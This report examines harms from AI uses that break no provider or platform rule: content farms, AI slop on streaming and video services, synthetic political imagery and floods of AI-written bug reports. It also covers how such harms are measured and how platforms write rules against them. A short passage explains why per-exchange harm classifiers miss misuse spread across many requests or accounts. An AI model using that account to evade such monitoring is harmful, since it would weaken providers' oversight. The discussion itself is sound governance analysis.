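# Governing AI uses that are harmful yet fall within usage policies

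## How a permitted use of AI can do harm

Companies that supply generative AI systems forbid some uses outright, such as fraud or sexual images of children. Other uses cause within-policy harm, which is harm from a use that the supplier's rules, as written or as enforced, do not forbid. Much of it is also cumulative harm, which appears only when many acts, each doing little or no harm, add up. A person who asks for a podcast script, a flattering campaign picture or a report of a software bug has usually done nothing wrong. But many thousands of such requests can fill a podcast catalogue with material that hardly anyone wants, leave voters unsure which pictures are real, or overwhelm the volunteers who have to read the bug reports.

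### Two sets of rules, applied one item at a time

A permitted use of AI that does harm involves four parties. An AI provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, supplies the generative model to individuals or other businesses. A user instructs the model and uses the result. A platform, such as YouTube, Spotify, Amazon or the code-hosting site GitHub, hosts, ranks or sells what people submit. The audience watches, listens to or reads the submission, or in some settings has to examine it and decide what to do with it. One company can hold two of these roles. For example, *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) notes that Google built its video model Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts.

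The provider's usage policy is a contract term that limits what customers may do with the model. The platform's content rules, as defined by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, set out what people can and cannot post there and the penalties for breaking the rules. The two sets of rules can differ. The technology news site 404 Media gave the example of people who flood Facebook with AI-generated images, who may sometimes break Facebook's rules but do not break those of the image generators. The provider seldom learns where an image ends up, and the platform that hosts it seldom learns how many others the same person generated.

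Both sides also tend to judge items one at a time. On the platform side, Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) described the usual picture of moderation as a rough copy of a court, in which moderators apply a rule to one post after another and users can ask for a review. She argued that this picture misleads lawmakers because the important decisions about such a large system come before any individual case.

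AI providers have a similar habit, for technical reasons. The standard safeguard is a classifier, a program trained to score each exchange between user and model for harm. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how monitoring systems then combine the scores into figures such as a user's violation rate. That rate doesn't reflect volume, so it is zero both for a user with no flagged requests out of ten and for a user with none out of a hundred thousand. The paper gives the example of a request to click a button on a website. The request alone doesn't show whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, an operation that fakes clicks on advertisements to defraud the advertising system.

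*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a more general account of why this kind of harm escapes notice. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, whereas a gradual change may leave no record. Its causes are hard to separate because people bring their own habits and circumstances to the technology. Measuring it also requires choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline, which a test of single outputs avoids. This is a position paper, mostly about long-running conversations with chatbots, and it has no data on content floods. Its caution that repetition alone is not evidence of harm, and that assessors have to specify the bad outcome they are looking for, applies to floods too.

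### The 2024 study

The usual formulation of the problem comes from Google research. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, June 2024) analyzes 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found the cases with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with manual keyword searches. Two of them independently read each report, recorded the tactics and, where the reporting allowed, inferred the goal. The team defined misuse as any deliberate use of generative AI that may cause harm downstream. Because this definition does not require a broken rule, the study could include cases that a provider's enforcement records would leave out.

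In nearly nine in ten cases, people used the tools' readily available capabilities, which took little technical skill, rather than attacking the models. The most common goal was to influence opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). A common strategy among those seeking profit was content farming, which means producing material in vast quantities. Private users, and sometimes small companies, produced low-quality articles, books and product advertisements for sites such as Amazon and Etsy to cut costs and earn advertising revenue.

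The researchers concluded that easy access to the tools had led to lower-level forms of misuse that are often "neither overtly malicious nor explicitly violate these tools' content policies". They still expected harm, because people might come to distrust digital information in general and would have to spend more effort checking it.

The study doesn't count the cases that broke no terms, so it is unclear how many "often" means. 404 Media reported that the finding covered the vast majority of the harms, but the evidence doesn't support that much. The study lists influencing opinion and making money among goals that are "not inherently adversarial", but a use with such a goal can still violate policy. The profit category, for example, includes sexual deepfakes of celebrities, which providers generally forbid.

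For this report, a more serious weakness of the sample is that it relies on news outlets, which favor startling incidents over routine harms such as yet another dull travel guide. Marchal and colleagues acknowledged that less noticeable harm may get less press, leaving blind spots in the data. A single report can also cover a very large number of items. 404 Media pointed to one of its own stories, about a man who had made 53,190 non-consensual images. The 191 cases therefore show that within-policy harm exists and what forms it took early on, but not how common it was. The study also did not compare AI with older methods. In *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, a summary for Google DeepMind's website, Marchal and Xu (2024) added that anecdotal evidence suggested traditional content manipulation was still more prevalent at the time. The study predates the video generators and autonomous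 agents of 2025 and 2026.

### Three kinds of case

The most familiar kind of permitted but harmful use is making AI slop, which is low-quality AI-generated content produced cheaply and in bulk, usually for views or money. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, the American podcast company Inception Point AI had eight employees in late 2025 and spent about a dollar on each episode, which made a profit once 20 people had listened. Topics ranged from local pollen counts to celebrity biographies. Staff listened to episodes on hard news or politics before release, but no one checked most of the others. The hosts announced that they were AI, although none of the three major podcast platforms required it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 4,749 of the company's shows listed on the hosting service Spreaker.

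These numbers call for some caution because the production figures came from the company. In a September 2026 interview, its chief executive suggested that some of the enterprise may have been a publicity stunt (Podnews, *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?*, 2026). By then the network had shrunk to about 300 active shows and the company was turning to business customers, according to Spot and Web's *Podcast AI, il ridimensionamento* (2026). At a production cost of one dollar an episode, another company could still afford to mass-produce podcasts in the same way.

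People dispute whether such shows are slop. The chief executive called people who apply the word to all AI content "probably lazy luddites". Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful defence in *Why Slop Matters*. They argue that people want more specialised content than human makers can afford to produce, because most niche audiences are too small to repay the cost, and that cheap generation fills the gap. They add that critics once dismissed as kitsch some popular art that now hangs in museums. Li and Banks, who analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop, included the disagreement in their definition by calling slop "audience-contested". The defence is reasonable for the 20 people who wanted a pollen report, but it does not address the burden on everyone else who has to search past the other 2,999 episodes. That burden makes the case a matter of governance as well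 as taste.

Another case is undisclosed synthetic self-presentation, in which people use AI to make themselves or their cause look better without telling the audience. In one example that Marchal and colleagues collected, consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used generative AI to fabricate positive news stories for her campaign website. Staff of an Argentine presidential candidate altered images and videos to show him as a strong leader, including as a soldier in battle. Politicians have always polished their image, and a single flattering picture deceives few people about anything important. But the researchers worried that as the practice spreads, the public will lose the ability to tell genuine portrayals from manufactured ones. Politicians can then dismiss real, damaging recordings of themselves as AI-generated.

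Recreating the voices of the dead belongs to the same group of cases. In February 2024 two activist groups generated recordings in the voices of people killed in school shootings to press the US Congress to act on guns. Consent, which the dead cannot give, matters more here than concealment. The practice has since moved into entertainment. Users of OpenAI's now-defunct video generator Sora 2 made clips of Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr., and Li and Banks report that both men's families objected.

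The remaining kind of harm is the overload of people who must review submissions. The clearest record comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. AI made it easy to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounties would end on January 31, 2026.

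Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by spring the false reports to curl had practically gone, and accurate ones had replaced them in far greater numbers. In the first half of 2026, reports arrived at four to five times the rate of 2024. There was more than one a day, many were hundreds of lines long, and checking them took up nearly all of his working days. He declines to call these reports slop because they identify real problems. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, count the needless length as slop because it adds work without helping the reviewer. On either view, the reporters acted in good faith and curl became safer, but the people checking the reports were still close to exhaustion, so this kind of harm can occur without bad intent or bad quality.

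### Cheap to make, costly to judge

The pollen podcast and the bug report both involve the same asymmetry. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a paper on open-source software, says this asymmetry arises when the effort of producing one more item falls faster than the effort of assessing it. If *n* items arrive and each takes *t* minutes to judge, reviewers need *n* × *t* minutes, however little effort the items took to make. AI has sharply increased *n* but reduced *t* much less.

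If a podcast episode lasts ten minutes, listening once to all 3,000 episodes from one week would take 500 hours. That is a full working week for more than twelve people, and the company has eight. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, listening to an episode once would cost over three dollars, while making it costs one dollar.

The effort needed to report a software flaw also used to help reviewers filter reports. A person who had spent days demonstrating a flaw probably had a reason to think it was real. The demonstration was once the hard part of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Reviewers therefore lose a way to judge reports, as well as the time they spend on them.

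The person who saves effort by using AI is rarely the one who has to judge the output. Baltes and colleagues call this an externality, the economist's term for a burden that falls on someone other than whoever caused it, and compare reviewers' time to a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze. Their earlier study of 1,154 posts by software developers, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), includes a team with six reviewers that received 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. The burden of mass content is spread more thinly, across listeners who have to skip it and platforms that have to sort it. The burden of synthetic self-presentation falls on voters and journalists, who have to establish whether a picture is real.

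AI can do some of the judging too, which weakens the asymmetry. Automated reviewers handle large volumes at almost no extra cost per item, as *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) points out, though they may struggle with novel problems and with a project's unstated design goals. In Stenberg's experience, AI reviewers often find faults after the humans have run out of remarks, but they are not good enough to replace the humans. AI review can therefore reduce *t*, but as long as a person has to approve some part of each submission, *t* does not fall to zero and the total still grows with *n*.

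### Three meanings of "within policy"

People who call a use "within policy" can mean quite different things, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes no rule covers the use. Marchal and colleagues include the recreated voices among practices that do not necessarily violate a model's content policies. Better detection would not help, because there is no breach to detect. Someone has to decide whether a rule should exist and what it would prohibit.

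In other cases a rule exists but is vague, and nobody enforces it against the use in question. Spam is a likely example. Before launching its computer-use tool, which lets a model operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people make and spread spam, and prepared to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse. But reviewers could disagree about whether a network of 4,749 podcasts is spam, since one would see an advertising-funded publisher whose hosts openly identify themselves as AI and another would see bulk filler. If the rule does not settle the question, staff will probably leave the account alone, and the use becomes permitted in practice.

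The last possibility is a real breach that is visible only across many requests or accounts. The click farm breaks a clear rule against fraud, though each click looks innocent on its own. Anthropic's researchers built a system called *Clio* (2024), which groups conversations by topic, partly to find coordinated misuse that is "invisible at the individual conversation level". Looking at whole accounts is of limited help because accounts are easy to replace. Stenberg tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports, but they could return under a new name the next day, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers that covered one of his talks.

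Sometimes, though, a harmful pattern across accounts involves no breach. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Baltes and colleagues, different people had been running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs. A provider that examined all of their accounts together would have found the pattern but no user who had broken a rule.

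## Measuring the harm

Whether a pattern like that one justifies a rule depends on how much harm it does. News coverage usually reports the number of AI-made uploads first, because a platform can count them without knowing anything about its audience. That count is a reasonable starting point, but a song that nobody plays does very little harm. The next measure is prevalence, the share of what people see or hear that belongs to the category in question. The remaining measures, in order, are displacement (human work that earns less or never gets made because of the uploads), the time reviewers lose, and loss of trust. The later measures are closer to the harm but harder to obtain, because displacement and loss of trust can be detected only by comparison with people or markets that the uploads did not reach.

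Submissions that someone has to review are an exception to this order. A bug report takes up a maintainer's afternoon whether or not the public ever sees it, so the total reviewing time already roughly measures the harm.

### From uploads to listeners

The music-streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to a company announcement from October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of all deliveries, a level first passed in July (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*), but they account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties.

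If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all listening on the service, even though AI music is about half of what arrives on a busy day. Because the 85% is an "up to" figure, the genuine share could be higher, but it could not exceed 3% even with no fraud at all. Faking plays clearly breaks the rules, and Deezer pays no royalties on the fake streams it detects, so any within-policy harm to listeners or musicians has to come from the small remainder of genuine plays.

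Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which partly explains their low share of listening, so that low share doesn't show that AI music would be harmless on services without such measures. Comparing the upload share with the listening share is also a little unfair, because the upload share covers one day's arrivals while streams draw on the whole catalog, including decades of old favorites. Most new songs by human beginners probably get few plays too. A better comparison would take all the tracks delivered in one month and measure what share of their plays went to the AI ones. Every number here also depends on Deezer's own detector, which the company licenses to others, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as large and the tool as reliable.

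People who switch to Deezer provide some evidence about services without its exclusions. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that more than 53,000 people moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who used streaming services thought they had none. The figures come from different groups of people, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

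The "at least one" threshold is also easy to meet. Suppose that one in every thousand songs people save is AI-made. A library of 1,000 songs would then have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of containing at least one. Most listeners can therefore have encountered AI music even if it makes up a tiny part of what they hear. The share of listeners reached is relevant to questions such as whether people know what they are listening to, but it is a poor measure of the losses to human music.

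### What people see

Much of the evidence on video comes from outsiders, who have to sample what the platforms show. They can't just count AI labels, because Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found platform-applied labels on only a third of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags on ordinary subjects, such as #health, #history and #trump, using accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently coded the top 30 results of each search without seeing the captions or labels (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*). About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery (183 of 720 in the first collection and 161 of 690 ten days later). The share on Instagram was much lower; the paper reports 4.9%, but its counts by country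 add up to 19 of 690, which is under 3%.

The team chose search results because a feed adapts to its user, so no single feed is typical. But this means a video counts the same whether a hundred people saw it or ten million did. The team also picked some subjects because AI images about them had already gone viral, which probably raised the share. The study measured AI imagery rather than slop. It included political satire, and 60 of the first 183 videos mixed AI pictures with other footage. A closer measure of slop is the share of AI items on TikTok posted by accounts specializing in automated AI content, which was more than 80%.

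A later investigation, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, followed 354 accounts of this type. Their roughly 43,000 posts, most of them made with AI, drew 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 each. Unlike most of the AI songs on Deezer, these videos clearly reached an audience, though perhaps only because the recommendation system promoted them. But nobody can calculate their share of TikTok views without knowing the platform's total.

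For Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, staff opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 Shorts in its feed. They counted 104 videos (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", the company's term for compulsive, nonsensical video that is often but not always made with AI. The report's headline claim is that 21–33% of YouTube's feed may be slop or brainrot, but the 21% includes AI videos of any quality. Kapwing sells video-editing software, so it benefits from publicity among people who make videos and has little reason to play the problem down.

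The 500 videos were not independent draws, because a recommendation system chooses each video partly from how the account reacted to earlier ones, and the account's location and language also matter. The margin of error on the 21% is therefore wider than the roughly 3.6 percentage points that independent draws would give. One account's feed is much closer to a single observation than to 500, so a sounder test would open many accounts in different places and on different days.

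Kapwing repeated the exercise in May 2026 for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as slop, although one of the report's headings gives the share as one in three. Kapwing describes the result as nearly three times YouTube's, but the two tests were seven months apart, and the second counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals as slop, along with cheaply made compilations that had AI scripts and voices. The breakdown by subject is more useful than an average for the whole platform because it shows that slop is most common in children's content. Among 10,742 videos featured on popular tag pages, the share was 57% for children's content, 34% for health and about 1% for fashion.

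### Sampling by views

A better design comes from research on misinformation. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. The researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language, on health, climate, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics, and collected some 3.3 million posts. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, then sampled 500 for each platform in each country. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so one with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000.

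Professional fact-checkers classified every post in the sample, and a second checker independently reviewed 100 of each 500. Prevalence was then a simple ratio:

prevalence = misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

Misinformation made up 25% of what people saw on these subjects on TikTok, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.6% to 27.5%, and 1% on LinkedIn. The interval accounts for both sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers. The fact-checkers also found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% of that on YouTube. Multiplying the two shares suggests that AI-made misinformation was about 6% of what people saw on these subjects on TikTok, and a little over 2% on YouTube.

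The weighting makes this a measure of exposure. An unweighted sample would consist mostly of posts that hardly anyone saw, which is the same fault as in the upload counts. Science Feedback contrasts its measure with "discoverability", the share of bad results that people get when they search for suspicious terms, which an earlier pilot study had measured. But its own method still partly has this problem, because half of the keywords were terms that often or mainly occur in misleading posts, which may have raised the figures. The researchers used keywords because only LinkedIn gave them the random sample of posts that they had requested from all six platforms.

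The definition affected the result much more than chance did. When Science Feedback also counted abusive posts and posts that support a misleading story without stating a falsehood, TikTok's figure rose from 25% to 43%, with a margin of error of less than three points. People disagree more about what slop is than about what is false, so a slop figure will probably be at least as sensitive to the definition. Anyone who publishes one should give both a narrow and a broad figure, with examples of content that only the broad one counts.

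A platform could do all this without keywords, since it already records every view. It would need about 860 randomly chosen views to estimate a prevalence of around 10% to within two percentage points. At a minute per video, one person could review them in less than two days, and adding a second reviewer to test agreement would double the work. Separate figures for children or for particular countries would require a larger sample, but the cost would still be trivial for a company of this size.

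### Crowding out or filling gaps

Measures of prevalence don't show what the AI content replaced. Someone who watches a minute of AI video might otherwise have watched a minute of a person's animation, or nothing at all. The most alarming figure in the music industry is a forecast by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. Wendel cites its estimate that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. Deezer was among the companies that took part in the forecast. On Deezer today, even if every AI stream replaced a human one and earned full royalties, the loss would be at most 3%. The forecast therefore depends on a great deal of growth, on services doing less to limit AI music, or on losses outside streaming.

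*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero et al., 2025) reports an experiment on how AI tools affect people's contributions to a discussion. In groups of five, 680 Americans discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI help, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or conversation starters. All four tools made comments longer, and with the chat assistant the average rose from about 19 words to 29. But participants with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated other people's comments as less informative and of lower quality, and participants with any tool except suggested replies gave lower ratings to the replies they received.

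Møller and colleagues conclude that AI lowered the quality of the later conversation even among people who weren't using it. This is evidence of a spillover, though in a small and artificial setting. The participants knew that the tools were available, which may have made them judge the conversation more harshly, and half an hour of chat is too short to show whether good contributors would eventually leave.

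The argument that they would leave is, so far, mainly theoretical. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, starts with an editor, buyer or platform that has to decide whether to check how much real work went into an item. Checking pays only if

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*<sub>v</sub>

where *g* is how reliably a check tells careful work from quick AI output (from 0 to 1), Δ*q* is the difference in value between them, and *c*<sub>v</sub> is the cost of a check. As AI output comes to look more like careful work, *g* falls. Once checking no longer pays, everyone receives a reward based on the average quality of the pool. Suppose careful work is worth 10 and costs 7 to make, while quick work is worth 2. With 80% careful work in the pool, the average reward is 8.4 and careful producers cover their costs. At 50% the average is 6, so some of them give up,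 which lowers the average again.

As evidence, Cao cites a report that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 submissions it examined from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each of those submissions had three to five reviewers, who missed the fabrications. This supports the first half of the theory, that checking fails, but doesn't show that careful researchers drop out. The theory seems most plausible where someone pays or gives credit before finding out whether the work is good, as with journals and hiring. It seems to fit streaming services less well, because a listener can skip a dull song after ten seconds, and Deezer's figures suggest that listeners mostly never play the AI songs.

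A second theory allows for gains as well as losses. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models people who work in pairs on a shared product and split the benefit. Each person can do the work by hand at cost *c*<sub>h</sub>, use AI at a lower cost *c*<sub>a</sub>, or do nothing. If both work by hand, each receives a benefit *b*. Half of *b* comes from each person's own effort, so without AI people work only if *b* is greater than 2*c*<sub>h</sub>. Tasks that meet this condition are "high-incentive", and the rest, which nobody would do by hand, are "low-incentive".

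The model then assumes that AI output gets worse as more people use it, because new AI models train on the output of old ones, an effect called model collapse. If *x* is the share of people using AI, the benefit from AI work is *b* − *mx*, where *m* is the severity of the collapse. People copy whichever choice has the highest payoff until nobody gains by switching. With the paper's illustrative values (*c*<sub>h</sub> = 2 and *c*<sub>a</sub> = 1.5), the average payoff changes as follows.

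| Type of task | Payoff without AI | Change with weak collapse (*m* = 0.4) | Change with strong collapse (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-incentive (*b* = 3.5) | 0 | +1.6 | +0.375 |
| High-incentive (*b* = 4.5) | 2.5 | +0.1 | −0.25 |

In the losing case, half of the people end up using AI. Its quality has by then dropped so far that they do no better than those who work by hand, and everyone has an even chance of getting a partner who supplies poorer work. Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls for high-incentive tasks when collapse is strong enough to keep some people working by hand. With weaker collapse, everyone uses AI, and welfare falls only if *m* exceeds the saving *c*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>a</sub>. The paper's title is too sweeping, because AI raises welfare in three of the four cases in the table.

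The distinction between low-incentive and high-incentive tasks still helps in thinking about slop. A daily podcast on one town's pollen count is a low-incentive task that nobody would do by hand, so it counts as a gain in the model. Songs and journalism are high-incentive. But the loss depends entirely on *m*, which is assumed rather than measured, and models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. The model also omits the effort of searching through a crowded catalog, which is the main complaint about the pollen podcast. It could therefore overstate or understate the harm.

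### Trust

Surveys measure trust cheaply, but the answers tend to reflect people's general mood about AI. In the Ipsos survey that Wendel describes, the share of Americans who called AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. The drop could be a response to bad songs or to a year of news about AI and jobs.

A more telling measure is how often people suspect one another. Møller and colleagues asked participants which members of their group had used AI. In groups without any AI tool, people suspected about 14% of the others, presumably wrongly in most cases. In groups with a tool, they suspected between 38% and 44%. A platform could run a similar test by showing users a mix of genuine and AI-made posts and recording how often they reject the genuine ones. If that rate rises over time, the volume of AI-made posts is harming honest contributors, even if no fake has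 fooled anyone.

### Do small exposures add up?

The idea of cumulative harm rests on the assumption that many slight effects add up to a large one. This assumption can fail for opinions. Suppose a chatbot's first slanted answer on a subject moves a user's opinion by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. A hundred such answers would move it by ten points if each had the same effect. But people may start to discount an argument they have heard before, or forget it between conversations, and the total might then never reach one point.

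Repetition alone is not evidence of harm, as Li, Jiang and Liu warned. Anyone who claims that thousands of flattering AI pictures are shifting an electorate needs evidence of their total effect from a study that follows people for weeks alongside a comparison group. Multiplying the number of pictures by a guess at each one's effect isn't enough.

Some harms can be simply added up, such as the time reviewers spend on reports that are each harmless, or the royalties lost when a service divides a fixed pool by the number of plays. An accurate count of submissions or streams provides most of the information needed to measure these harms. Measuring changes in belief, taste and trust requires data on how the effect varies with exposure, because it may level off early, or stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

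## Writing a rule for content that breaks no existing rule

To act on a harm it has measured, a platform needs a rule that covers the harmful items and no others. "No AI slop" is too vague, because moderators and users would have to guess what it covers. A usable rule can be based on the content's origin (whether AI made it), its quality, the conduct behind it (such as mass production or repetition), or its effect on other people. Real rules often combine these bases, but each fails in a different way.

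### What platforms had written by mid-2025

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms. Between April and June 2025, they collected 2,518 pages that mentioned AI, including terms of service, help pages and company blogs, and picked out the passages about AI-generated content. Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for such content, while the other 13 relied on their general rules. The researchers sorted the rules into six types, and most platforms used more than one.

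| What the platform does | Number of platforms |
|---|---|
| Applies its existing content rules to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Requires or encourages disclosure, or adds AI labels itself | 18 |
| Offers users guidance on AI content or control over how much they see | 17 |
| Controls what its own AI tools produce and how users share it | 14 |
| Limits earning money from AI-generated content | 6 |
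| Restricts posting or sharing AI content that is otherwise acceptable | 5 |

The most common type does nothing about within-policy harm. If a platform adds the words "including through AI" to its ban on impersonation, the ban still covers only impersonation. Disclosure rules also apply to content that breaks no other rule, but they usually require only a label. Only the last two types limit what people can post, spread or earn when they break no other rule. Nine of the 40 platforms had at least one of these two types, and two had both. Most of the nine were sites for art, writing or expert knowledge, and none was a big video platform.

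The study recorded what platforms published, which may differ from what they enforced, and it has become outdated quickly. The sample left out Snapchat, and at the time LinkedIn had no AI-specific restriction. By August 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed measures at eight large platforms, ranging from labels to limits on payment.

### Origin

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has one of the simplest rules. As of July 2026, its *Policy* (2026) bans all use of generative AI in posts, whether someone pastes in a chatbot's answer or has AI "reword" their own. The ban dates from 2022. According to Techzine, the site argued that its users expect answers from humans, that AI can't reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer could easily get one elsewhere.

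With a ban on using AI to write, moderators don't have to judge whether an answer is good, and people know whether they have obeyed the rule. The ban makes most sense where readers come for what a person has to say. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, forbids using chatbots to draft or revise a review, and a restaurant review is worth little unless the reviewer ate there. But the rule also prohibits a diner from using AI to fix the grammar of an honest review, and it doesn't stop someone from inventing a meal without AI.

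Snapchat's rule is narrower. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026), published on July 31, makes "wholly AI-generated videos" ineligible for recommendation on Spotlight, the app's feed of public videos. Videos that people enhance or edit with Snapchat's own AI tools stay eligible and carry a notice. Snap has a commercial reason to keep those tools attractive. The announcement doesn't define "wholly", so a few seconds of a real face might exempt a video. It also doesn't mention edits made with other companies' tools, although the result could look identical.

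Other platforms that define AI-generated content differ on how much AI use it takes to qualify. Gao and colleagues found definitions on only nine platforms. TikTok's definition covers anything that machine learning generated or modified, whereas Pixiv, an art-sharing site, counts a work only if AI did all or most of the production. A photographer who uses AI to replace a gray sky has made AI-generated content on TikTok but probably not on Pixiv.

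The larger problem is that whether AI made something is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, and clearer definitions would not fix that. Accurate AI-written bug reports made curl safer, and people can make worthless videos without AI. Some of the Reddit users Li and Banks studied rejected content only because AI made it. When shown an AI image with a message they approved of, they wanted a human artist to redraw it. One user conceded that even Elsagate, a scandal over disturbing YouTube videos aimed at children, involved more artistry than AI slop. Many people may share that preference for human-made work, but a rule based on it would allow the Elsagate videos.

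Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow's parent network, seems to object less to AI than to unchecked answers. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a tool the network tested while the ban stood. The tool wrote answers with AI and hid them until users had "verified, edited and curated" them. Moderators can't tell from a post whether its author checked it, so the ban on AI is a rough substitute for a ban on unchecked answers.

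### Quality

Banning posts because AI wrote them would be drastic on LinkedIn. The detection company Pangram flagged more than 40% of the site's long posts as entirely AI-generated, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). LinkedIn's rule therefore depends mainly on a post's quality. The company defines slop as low-effort AI content that may sound polished but "lacks any real unique perspective or substance" (quoted in TechRadar). Using AI as a writing aid remains acceptable. Flagged posts stay online but don't spread beyond the author's immediate network, according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*.

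On July 30, 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the menu on each post. Its product chief, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", and that the clicks would help the company tune its models (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The company also introduced classifiers that keep slop "or other low-quality content" out of recommendations (Tubefilter, 2026).

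This definition leaves room for good work made with AI and targets what people complain about. The largest theme in Li and Banks's data was visible defects, including fused bodies, incoherent plots and invented history. But in practice, members' clicks and what the models learn from them determine the definition, so nobody can read it before posting. Some of the million people who used the button in its first two weeks may have clicked only because they disliked the author or the opinion.

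The telltale signs are also unreliable. TechRadar reports that LinkedIn is looking for heavy use of em dashes and phrases like "it's not X, it's Y". Many people wrote that way before chatbots existed, and a mass producer can tell a model to avoid both habits with one instruction. Visible defects will also become less useful as generators improve. Kommers and colleagues list "superficial competence" among the typical features of slop, and it is much harder to prove that polished content is empty than to point out a cat with five legs.

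LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests but gave no figures for false positives, as The Next Web pointed out. For a quality rule, accuracy means agreement with whoever labeled the test posts. If two careful people would often label the same post differently, 94% accuracy does little to show whether the rule is fair. Srinivasan's later report that members were seeing 40% less slop has the same weakness, because it depends on LinkedIn's changing classification of slop.

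In April 2026 Snapchat deleted "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" from its list of content that creators can't earn money from, along with a reference to "generic or static reactions". Duong (2026), in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*, notes that Snapchat also removed the only mention of AI tools, which could allow payment for AI-generated videos. Terms like "formulaic" are hard to apply consistently because they also describe most detective series and pop songs. Three months later, Snap chose a test based on content's origin to decide what to recommend.

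### Conduct

Rogelberg reports that Spotify removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in twelve months. A platform can enforce a rule against bulk uploading without deciding whether the songs are good or whether a human sang them. It already has the upload records, and the same limit applies to everyone. A rule based on conduct also suits cumulative harm better than rules on the other bases, because it can limit volume directly.

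Kommers and colleagues doubt that anyone will draw a formal line between slop and other content. But two of the three features they consider typical of slop concern its production rather than its merit. Slop takes far less effort than the same result would take without AI, and it suits mass production. A platform can act on those features by limiting volume, without having to define slop. YouTube's policy on "inauthentic content", which governs payment, also targets mass production.

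LinkedIn judges comments by both their quality and the conduct of the person posting them. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes classifiers that examine the wording of comments and how often and in what pattern someone posts them. For example, a person using an automated tool might comment much faster than anyone could type.

It is hard to decide where to set the limit and what to count. A cap of 20 uploads a day would catch a news agency and miss a spammer who stops at 19. If the platform exempts established publishers, newcomers will reasonably complain. An operator can also easily avoid a cap on each channel by spreading uploads across many channels. The podcast company Inception Point AI had so many shows that each averaged less than one episode a week. A limit per show would have caught almost nothing, so the rule has to count everything that one operator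 publishes.

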